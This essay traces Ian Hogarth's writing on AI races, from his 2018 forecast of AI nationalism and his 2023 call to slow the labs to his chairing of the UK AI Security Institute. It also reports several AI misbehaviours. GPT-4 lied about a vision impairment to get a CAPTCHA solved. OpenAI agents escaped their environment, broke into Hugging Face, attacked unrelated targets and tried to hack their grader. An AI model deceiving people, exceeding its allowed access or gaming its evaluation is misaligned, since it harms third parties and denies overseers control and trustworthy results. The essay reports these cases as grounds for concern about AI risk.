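# Ian Hogarth on the AI race between companies and between states

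## 2018: a forecast that states would race to build AI

Ian Hogarth is a British technology investor who has chaired the UK government's AI safety body since June 2023. He studied engineering at Cambridge, specialised in machine learning (software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules), then spent a year in Beijing learning Mandarin. In 2007 he co-founded Songkick, which helps music fans find concerts. He says he has invested in more than 50 machine-learning start-ups since 2014, and his investments include the AI company Anthropic. He has also co-written the annual State of AI Report since 2018. His investments gave him a stake in the industry he writes about. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build general-purpose models when he took the government post, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's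 AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

Much of Ian Hogarth's public writing on AI is about racing. In 2018 he forecast a race between states, and in 2023 he asked AI companies to slow theirs down. The prize in both races is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, including producing new scientific knowledge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a different definition, which requires only that AI do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that train the most capable general models. Compute is the processing power used to train and run those models. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, and a common worry about any race to AGI is that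 it leaves too little time for this work.

### Why states would race

In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth predicted that progress in machine learning would lead to "AI nationalism", a new kind of geopolitics in which states protect and promote their own AI industries. He had spent nine months presenting versions of the essay as a talk to researchers, investors and politicians.

Hogarth expected AI to unsettle relations between countries in three ways. Economically, it would create vast new businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and the country that invested most effectively might end up the strongest. It would also change warfare through cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and in the extreme case a country that invested early and aggressively might gain military supremacy. He suspected that the deepest effect would come from faster science. For example, a country that used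 AI to build the first viable fusion reactor would have an advantage reaching far beyond AI.

Hogarth's case for government action depends on who owns the AI companies, since a country could otherwise let others do the inventing and buy the results. He counted seven companies that dominated commercial AI (Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu). All were American or Chinese, and the American ones paid even less tax abroad than at home. A country that loses jobs to their software therefore also misses out on the tax revenue it would need to support the people who lost them. Hogarth drew on a prediction by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's Chinese business, that such countries would have to bargain with Washington or Beijing for welfare money and become economic dependents. Hogarth called this a new kind of colonialism. Clifford, an investor whom Hogarth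 thanks in the essay, wrote of "AI client states" that same month in his newsletter, *Matt's Thoughts In Between*.

Finally, Hogarth argued that states are slow to act but act with force once they start. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, employed nobody in 1941 and more than 100,000 people within three years, at a cost of $25 billion in 2016 money. Hogarth asked what would happen if Britain, which then planned to spend about £500 million of public money on AI over several years, spent something closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion. If states behaved like this, he wrote, total investment in AI research and commercialisation could rise to between 10 and 100 times its 2018 level, and AGI would probably arrive sooner. He granted that more money does not always bring more progress, but thought it prudent to assume that it would. He concluded that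 research to reduce the risks needed investment immediately. He wrote little else about AGI safety in the essay, which is mostly about power and money.

### Nine things a state can do

Hogarth listed the actions open to a government that wants to advance its interests in AI, beginning with those that governments had taken most often over the previous decade:

1. Fund research or academic institutions.
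2. Shape standards and regulations to suit domestic concerns and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a major customer of domestic champions.
6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block their partnerships with foreign companies.
9. Nationalise them.

He expected much more activity near the bottom of the list within a few years, and some of it had already begun. The US had used its foreign-investment committee against Chinese buyers of American technology firms, and France had announced in January 2018 that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval.

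His main example was DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million, before its program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game Go. Hogarth called it arguably the most important AI lab on the planet. He thought Google had been an excellent owner, and he conceded that in 2014 DeepMind would have struggled to raise the nearly half a billion dollars it needed to follow a similar plan alone. But he found it hard to believe that the sale had not left Britain worse off, and he asked whether the government should have blocked it or should even now buy the lab back. He thought neither main party was ready for the question. Conservative MPs cited the failure of British Leyland, the carmaker that the state had rescued in the 1970s, while Labour's plans for public ownership focused on railways and water. Clifford mildly disagreed about Labour, because he had heard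 that people around its leadership were open to radical ideas on technology.

### What he wanted instead

Hogarth wrote that predicting something is different from thinking it good, and he called nationalism a dangerous path. In the long term, he hoped AI would become a global public good, like GPS or the protocols that run the internet, under a non-profit world organisation, which he described as a cross between Wikipedia and the UN. He still held the idea a year later, when Thornhill (2019), in *AI angel-investor Ian Hogarth*, reported that he was working on something like "the Linux of AI", a reference to the free operating system that programmers around the world maintain together.

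He thought it naive to expect that outcome soon, and in the meantime he proposed what he called AI patriotism. The term draws on George Orwell's 1945 distinction between patriotism, which is devotion to a place and a way of life that one has no wish to force on others, and nationalism, which is "inseparable from the desire for power". Under AI patriotism, a smaller country such as Britain, Canada, Singapore or South Korea should be strong enough in AI to protect its interests and have a say in international decisions, without trying to dominate. Hogarth also thought that the stronger these countries were in the short term, the more likely the global public good became in the long term. He gives little argument for that link, though his case depends heavily on it. Several middle powers with strong AI capabilities might negotiate a shared institution, or they might just add more competitors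 to the race. Orwell's distinction is also hard for outsiders to apply, since a government that blocks a foreign takeover looks much the same whether its motive is defence or ambition.

Hogarth wanted "something analogous to The Baruch Plan", led by organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to counterbalance the national agenda. The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority with powers of inspection, after which the US would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union would not accept it. Clifford immediately pointed out that the plan had failed and asked whether anyone would do better with AI. The organisations Hogarth hoped would lead have since weakened his case. In 2018 he praised OpenAI as a non-profit and a step in the right direction, but it set up a profit-making arm the next year and in 2025 turned it into a public benefit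 corporation, which has shareholders. DeepMind is still part of Google.

### The forecasts after eight years

Spence (2019), in *The birth of AI nationalism*, judged ten months after the essay that its central prediction did not look exaggerated. Events since the essay have mostly supported the prediction on barriers to cross-border investment. In August 2018 the US Congress extended foreign-investment screening to minority stakes in sensitive technology firms. Since January 2022 British ministers have been able to block takeovers on national security grounds, and buyers must notify them of deals in AI. Since January 2025 the US has also restricted its own investors' dealings with Chinese AI companies. Hogarth had named several British companies that were still independent and asked what the government would do when a foreign giant made an offer. In 2024 the chip designer Graphcore, one of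 those companies, was sold to a Japanese buyer, and the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, another, to an American one. The government allowed both sales, although it had the power to block them.

Hogarth's list of nine measures omits export controls, Washington's most consequential measure, although he called semiconductors arguably the weakest link in China's strategy. In October 2022 the US barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, following a WIRED report, traces the controls to a few officials who had moved between a Washington think tank and the White House. The Trump administration has repeatedly reversed itself on restricting trade, according to the Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute at Cambridge.

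Direct investment is higher up the list, and the US government clearly made one in August 2025, when it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. No government has nationalised OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

Hogarth also expected labs to stop publishing some of their research to keep it from malicious actors. They did, though safety was only part of the reason. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and compute, citing both competition and safety. Chinese labs have become somewhat more open. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download.

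Hogarth wrongly predicted that the US government would bring no antitrust action against Google or Amazon, because for the time being it would care more about its strength against China. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023, while the government was also confronting China. A weaker version of his forecast was more accurate. After finding that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, a judge declined in September 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had brought new competition.

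Spending on AI has grown roughly as much as Hogarth imagined, but most of the money is private, whereas he had made the increase conditional on states spending public money. His baseline was an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, a report for Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), puts the 2026 infrastructure spending of five technology giants at up to $828 billion. That is about 28 to 41 times the baseline, within his range of 10 to 100. The comparison is rough, since not all of that infrastructure is for AI and the McKinsey figure covers more than buildings and chips. Public spending has grown much less. China's state semiconductor fund began with 138 billion yuan in 2014 and raised 344 billion for its third round in 2024, two and a half times as much.

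Given the same figures, his claim that smaller states could compete head to head on compute no longer holds. In 2018 the leading companies' compute costs ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, which Germany, Singapore, Britain or Canada could in theory have matched. The five companies plan to spend an average of about $166 billion each in 2026. Britain's entire defence budget, the most extreme comparison Hogarth made in 2018, was about $60 billion at the time. A patriotic strategy for a middle power could no longer depend on matching the largest companies' spending.

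### When a company and its government disagree

Hogarth predicted that the interests of states and companies would conflict. He cited a recent example in which more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

Anthropic's dispute with the same department went differently. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The law firm Herbert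 Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had meanwhile ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Most of the nine actions on Hogarth's list involve a state funding its champions or shielding them from foreigners. None quite covers what happened here, where a state penalised one of its own leading labs for setting conditions. Hogarth came closer when he quoted a passage from Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry about how Washington sometimes championed the big oil companies and at other times let them face populist attack.

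### Does talk of an arms race help to start one?

Some critics object more to the forecast's language of a race than to its accuracy. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a conference paper written before Hogarth's essay appeared, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both a race and talk of one could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They saw real shifts in strategy behind the talk, but wanted researchers to find ways of describing AI that encouraged collaboration.

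Others have since put the point more strongly. Verity Harding, once DeepMind's head of policy, calls the arms-race framing a self-fulfilling prophecy in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, a report on a collection of Cambridge essays from June 2026. She argues that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race act accordingly, and their rivals can see them doing it. Because nobody knows where the finish line is, the leaders' only rule becomes "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". The economist Diane Coyle adds, in the same collection, that the metaphor does particular harm to middle powers, because it makes a national interest in AI look like choosing a side. This is close to Hogarth's view, since his patriotism was supposed to give such countries a position of their own.

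In an entry on AI nationalism for a lexicon published by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, Kerry McInerney defines the term using Hogarth's phrase "a new kind of geopolitics". She argues that the rhetoric of AI nationalism gets its force from older ideas of racial and civilisational superiority, above all the "Yellow Peril", the Western fear of Asian people as a threat to civilisation. Her evidence comes mainly from American official documents, such as a 2021 report by a national commission that called the AI competition a contest of values. Her criticism therefore applies more to Washington's language than to Hogarth, who had lived in both the United States and China and wrote of his respect and affection for them.

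Hogarth partly answered this in 2018. He said that he used "arms race" mostly figuratively, for a competition in which the value each side creates depends partly on its strength relative to a rival, with a smaller literal component in weapons and cyberattack. But he also wrote that the race would come to resemble the nuclear one, and cited the Manhattan Project to show how fast a state can move. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. There is no sign that the commission took the analogy from Hogarth, and it was an obvious one to make. But a caveat in a blog post does little to stop politicians from using a metaphor that suits them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policymakers and industry leaders, especially in the United States, invoke the arms race as a reason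 not to regulate AI.

How far states are racing to AGI, if at all, remains in dispute. China has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, but Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence, which is a different goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the story of an American-Chinese race for dominance is largely a fiction and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The chip controls suggest that "fiction" is too strong, at least on the American side, but the spending figures fit the claim about companies well. Hogarth noted in 2018 that the companies were "competing furiously", but he wrote about them mainly as assets that states would fight over.

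## April 2023: the call to slow the race between AI companies

Five years after *AI Nationalism*, Hogarth's main subject had become the companies. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the Financial Times, Hogarth (2023) asked the labs to slow down and governments to make them do so. He traced his alarm to a dinner in London that February, where he asked an AI researcher how far away AGI was. The researcher thought it "possible from now onwards". Hogarth went home angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting everyone on Earth without democratic oversight. As an investor in AI, he counted himself among the people responsible.

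Hogarth found "AGI" too mild a name for what the labs were trying to build, so he called it God-like AI, a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself and can transform the world. In *AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things*, an instalment of a weekly blog on AI, Mowshowitz (2023) thought the name useful because people who hear "AGI" tend to picture a digital human with a few modest advantages. He also told his readers that the essay contained little they didn't already know. The essay mattered because it appeared on the newspaper's cover and for a while at the top of its website, and because an investor in the industry had written it.

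### The argument

Hogarth argued that nobody could rule out an early arrival of AGI, and that the leading companies were openly trying to build it. He did not claim to know when it would arrive, and estimates ran from a decade to half a century or more. His premise has held up well. By September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI's leaders and the head of Nvidia were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, although OpenAI defines the term by economically valuable work rather than new scientific knowledge.

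Hogarth's next premise is that capabilities jump as compute grows, and that nobody can predict where the jumps will come. He reported that the compute used to train AI models had grown a hundred million times in ten years, which works out to a doubling about every four and a half months. "We grow them," he wrote of these systems, which engineers don't write line by line. He added that a model with ten times more compute or data can suddenly behave very differently. His example was the American bar exam, where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored among the bottom 10% of candidates and GPT-4 among the top 10%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most candidates score near the middle, so a moderate rise in marks moves a model past many of them. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's compute secret, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

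He also worried about the nature of the new abilities. In a safety test before its release, GPT-4 had to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

Hogarth's third premise is that alignment is unsolved. Labs had trained their models to refuse harmful requests, but he called this progress mostly cosmetic because determined testers kept getting round it. He also argued that good intentions would not be enough, borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which the UN asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic without poisoning the fish. The AGI invents a catalyst that does this but also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Before the first nuclear test in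 1945, physicists could show that the bomb was almost certain not to set the atmosphere on fire, but nobody could do a comparable calculation for a large language model.

For the 2021 State of AI Report, Hogarth and his co-author had found fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main AGI labs. They made up 2% of DeepMind's staff and about 7% of OpenAI's. The share at Anthropic was 42%, but it was then new and small. Comparable figures for today are hard to find. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, then dissolved the team ten months later when its two leaders left. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gives no number. As Axios reported, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September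 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Finally, investors reward speed. DeepMind, the only AGI start-up of its day, raised $23 million in 2012. By 2023, at least eight organisations had raised $20 billion between them, an average of $2.5 billion for each of the eight and more than a hundred times what DeepMind raised in 2012. Hogarth added that he had struggled to persuade other investors to fund alignment, because venture capital paid better for making models more capable.

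From conversations with the people in charge of the AI companies and from their public statements, Hogarth identified three motives. They sincerely believed that success would be hugely positive for humanity, they had persuaded themselves that everyone would be better off if their own organisation controlled the result, and they wanted a place in history. Oddly, he did not include money. He knew many of them personally, which may have made him charitable. Karpf (2026) takes a harder line in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the pursuit of money shapes any new technology and that a few companies racing for market share and investors' cash are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

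### Why a lab that fears the outcome still hurries

Hogarth gives no formal model of the race, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published one ten years earlier, in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses its level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

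In an example with two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with complete safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and winning is worth almost 1 to it. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, which happens half the time. The team therefore gains about 0.01 and loses about 0.005. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting, which makes winning worth less, until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. They stop at s = 0.5, where the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

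With five teams the result is worse, because each has only a one-in-five chance of winning and so of suffering the consequences of its own carelessness. The teams settle at s = 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The general formula is s = µ/(en), and when this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by what happens when the teams know more. If everyone can see everyone's capability, the leading team needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the runner-up, and when the runner-up is close it drops nearly all its precautions. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

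| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every row of the table. In a case the table doesn't cover, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams can reduce the danger. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

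These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, and the model assumes a single winner and teams that know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds. But the model does explain how sincere people can behave as Hogarth described. A lab leader has a high e if he thinks the world is much better off with his own lab in control, or if he wants to go down in history as the first. Either kind of leader can dread a disaster and still cut corners, since holding back mostly helps a rival who might be worse.

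Experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The unsafe option brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing risk to the player, capped at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the unsafe choices; early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also mattered. The temptation could well be stronger in the real race, because a lab that loses control of an AI endangers everyone, whereas in the game the risk fell on the player who took it.

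In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race too. If so, some of the racing is a mistake, and argument alone might slow it. That seems more likely to work with governments than with companies, because a lab that unilaterally slows down can lose its investors and staff long before anyone builds AGI.

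### What Hogarth proposed

Hogarth had already signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who confirmed his signature on his website (Bengio, 2023). Hogarth called the letter a valuable first step but conceded that some of the signatures were fake and that some researchers the letter cited disagreed with it.

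The pause would probably have achieved little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, and Mowshowitz concluded that six months without training would set back its long-term progress by "approximately zero months". Competitors trying to catch up with GPT-4 had more to lose. Musk illustrated Hogarth's problem when he announced, within weeks of signing the call for a pause, that he would start a rival lab.

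Most of his own proposals were for governments. He expected models trained in 2024 to use up to 100 times the compute of the largest existing ones, so he thought governments had until the end of 2023 to take control by regulating access to the most advanced chips. No government restricted its own labs' access to chips that year. He was too pessimistic about the schedule, since OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

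Hogarth wrote that legislators should question lab leaders under oath about their timelines, the security problems found in testing and their evidence that they understood their systems, with independent experts there to cross-examine them. This proposal is in tension with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that rivals who know more about each other take more risks. But their result concerns knowledge of how close the competitors are, and a hearing could concentrate on dangers instead. Secrecy, which Rendall and colleagues argue is encouraged by racing, also makes public debate about the risks harder, in their view.

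Hogarth modelled his proposals on the regulation of biology. Narrowly useful AI would go through something like the trials for new drugs. God-like AI would face much stricter rules, like those for experiments to make viruses more dangerous, which governments have at times halted altogether. He illustrated the stricter rules with a thought experiment called The Island, in which experts would build God-like AI only inside a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Every other attempt would be illegal, and nothing could leave for commercial use until it was "provably safe". Because nobody knew how to prove that, the rules would have banned selling the technology indefinitely.

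An intergovernmental organisation would run the research, following the model of Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, which has no profit motive. Cern is a helpful comparison on ownership but much less so on enforcement, because it never had to take over companies worth billions or stop anyone else from building an accelerator. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. With that many projects, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone, and The Island works only if its ban covers every project.

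Hogarth also proposed a smaller step, in which leading labs would coordinate more closely or merge, as OpenAI's charter said it was willing to do. Of his proposals, this one has the clearest support in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, who recommend mergers as the best way to reduce the number of teams. Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI lab a week after the essay came out, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still compete.

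Hogarth also said he would keep backing start-ups that worked on alignment or narrowly useful AI, but could "no longer invest in those that further contribute to this dangerous race". He admitted that he had grappled with his own small stake in Anthropic, because the company spent heavily on alignment but was in the same race. He did not say that he would sell it. Two months later, he agreed with the UK government to sell holdings that also included companies making safety tools for general-purpose models, investments that his own rule allowed.

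Anthropic defends its place at the front by arguing that a careful leading company makes the others more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had won them over. Those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterwards. He also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", which was Hogarth's complaint.

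### Hype, present harms and the wrong moment

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, mocked the pause letter on Twitter and called people with Hogarth's concerns "doomers". The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argued that existentially dangerous AI was "hype" that companies used to attract attention and capital, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

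Hogarth replied that present and future harms overlap and that, with billions of dollars going into the field, society could afford to tackle both at once. He also noted that Gebru had urged engineers to build well-defined systems instead of trying to "build a God", and that many alignment researchers wanted the same. A newspaper column reposted by Today in the Markets similarly suggested that one camp was mostly arguing about the technology and the other about the society around it. These points answer the worry that attention to extinction crowds out attention to bias, but not the charge of hype, because if God-like AI is a sales pitch, there is no future harm to address.

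That charge is harder to sustain now. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Amodei says they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The incident did little damage, but it involved a real loss of control, of a kind critics could still call imaginary in 2023.

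Amodei instead objects that the 2023 call came too early. A pause "made little sense back then", he writes, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He may be right about technical research, but Hogarth also wanted time for the rest of the world to have a say, and legislatures did not need powerful models to begin. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If politics is that slow, it made sense to start early.

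### Would lab leaders welcome governments?

Hogarth wrote that many people at the frontier privately admitted they had no way to slow down together, and that they "would sincerely welcome governments stepping in". Readers could not check this at the time, but some of those leaders have since said much the same in public. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would need coordination. Amodei agreed that he would prefer more time, but said competition from geopolitical rivals stood in the way.

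In September Amodei went further, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He cited the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building its successors. He proposed that Anthropic give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, some of which would need government support because competitors face legal obstacles to coordinating. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Musk responded "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing development.

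So Hogarth read their general attitude correctly, but their response to particular laws has been different. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, on technology companies that say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all, and points out that the man asking for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

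The proposed slowdown also differs from what Hogarth asked for. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Under his plan Anthropic would remain a company selling frontier models, whereas Hogarth had wanted to turn it into something like Cern.

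Hogarth had assumed that government action was what was missing, and that it would probably take a catastrophe to get governments to act. The Hugging Face incident was much less serious than that, but it was enough to make OpenAI pause parts of its frontier development. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't.

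## June 2023 onward: building a government institute to test AI models

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. They told him that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them, he recalled in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by Malaysia's The Star. The next month his government made Hogarth chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new team with an initial £100 million and direct access to the prime minister. Hogarth said at the time that AI safety had been short of resources while capabilities accelerated.

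The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. That month, Hogarth published its first progress report and announced an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, again with Hogarth as chair. It has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

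The Star's report describes Hogarth as chair in May 2026, and the AI Security Institute lists him as chair on its website. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, but no new chair. Some biographical websites say instead that Hogarth left in the month the institute was renamed, perhaps because they mistook the new name for a new body.

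Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares after he took the job. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for $900 billion, or 225 times as much. His stake would have grown less, because each new round of investment dilutes earlier investors. He told the New York Times that the choice was "expensive" but right, and added, "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all."

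If he had kept the shares, he would have been chairing a body that tests Anthropic's models while profiting from their success. MPs have since raised a similar problem about Matt Clifford, the investor who replied to *AI Nationalism* in his newsletter in 2018. Clifford chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, and has taken a senior role at Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister.

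### The case for experts inside government

Hogarth's 2023 essay complained that a few companies were making decisions for everyone. A government that wants a say in those decisions needs staff who understand the technology, or it has to believe what the companies tell it. Sunak said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework." Hogarth told the New York Times that he believed "in the importance of getting the technology right" and that government had a role to play.

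This is a case for state capacity, meaning that a government itself has the staff, computing power and access to understand AI and act on what it learns. It goes beyond Hogarth's 2018 list, since a government could take all nine of those actions without employing anyone who could test a model. In a later statement to Parliament on the Institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued more broadly that only countries with a deep understanding of AI could build the capacity to deliver for their citizens.

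The theory is that the government hires experts, gets them access to new models, measures the models' dangerous capabilities, and informs ministers and companies, who then act. If any step fails, the later ones are much less useful.

### Hiring people whom the labs would pay more

The Institute has more than 100 technical staff, slightly more than the number of alignment researchers Hogarth and his co-author counted across the main AGI labs in 2021. The staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence services. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies.

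Some staff call their time at the Institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Turnover among its leaders has also been high. Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, was only interim director. Henry de Zoete, who had helped conceive the Institute while advising Sunak, became director in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *A troubling rogue AI incident*). A month later Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post for personal reasons.

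The Star's report compares £360 million of government money for the Institute, about $480 million, with the roughly $10 million its American counterpart would receive in 2026. This overstates the gap. The £360 million is evidently a total for several years, since the Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. At the same exchange rate, that is about $88 million, or nine times the American figure, not 48 times. The Institute also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Still, its yearly budget is about a ten-thousandth of what five large technology companies plan to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

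### Access that others can withdraw

At Bletchley Park the leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before release. No law obliged them to, and none does now.

The arrangement worked very well in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. This let Britain, whose best lab Google had bought twelve years earlier, examine one of the world's most dangerous models before almost anyone else. The Institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

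Five months later the access stopped. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior official said the reason was "because they're American companies", a clear statement of what Hogarth had called AI nationalism.

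The administration soon changed its mind, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the Institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

They also point out that Britain would need legislation to compel companies to share models. Such a law would help if a company were reluctant, since Britain could make testing a condition of selling there. It would help much less if the White House objected, because an American company caught between the two governments would probably delay its British launch. The Institute gives Britain some of the strength that AI patriotism called for, but the models it most needs to examine belong to American companies, which answer to the US government first.

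### What the tests can measure

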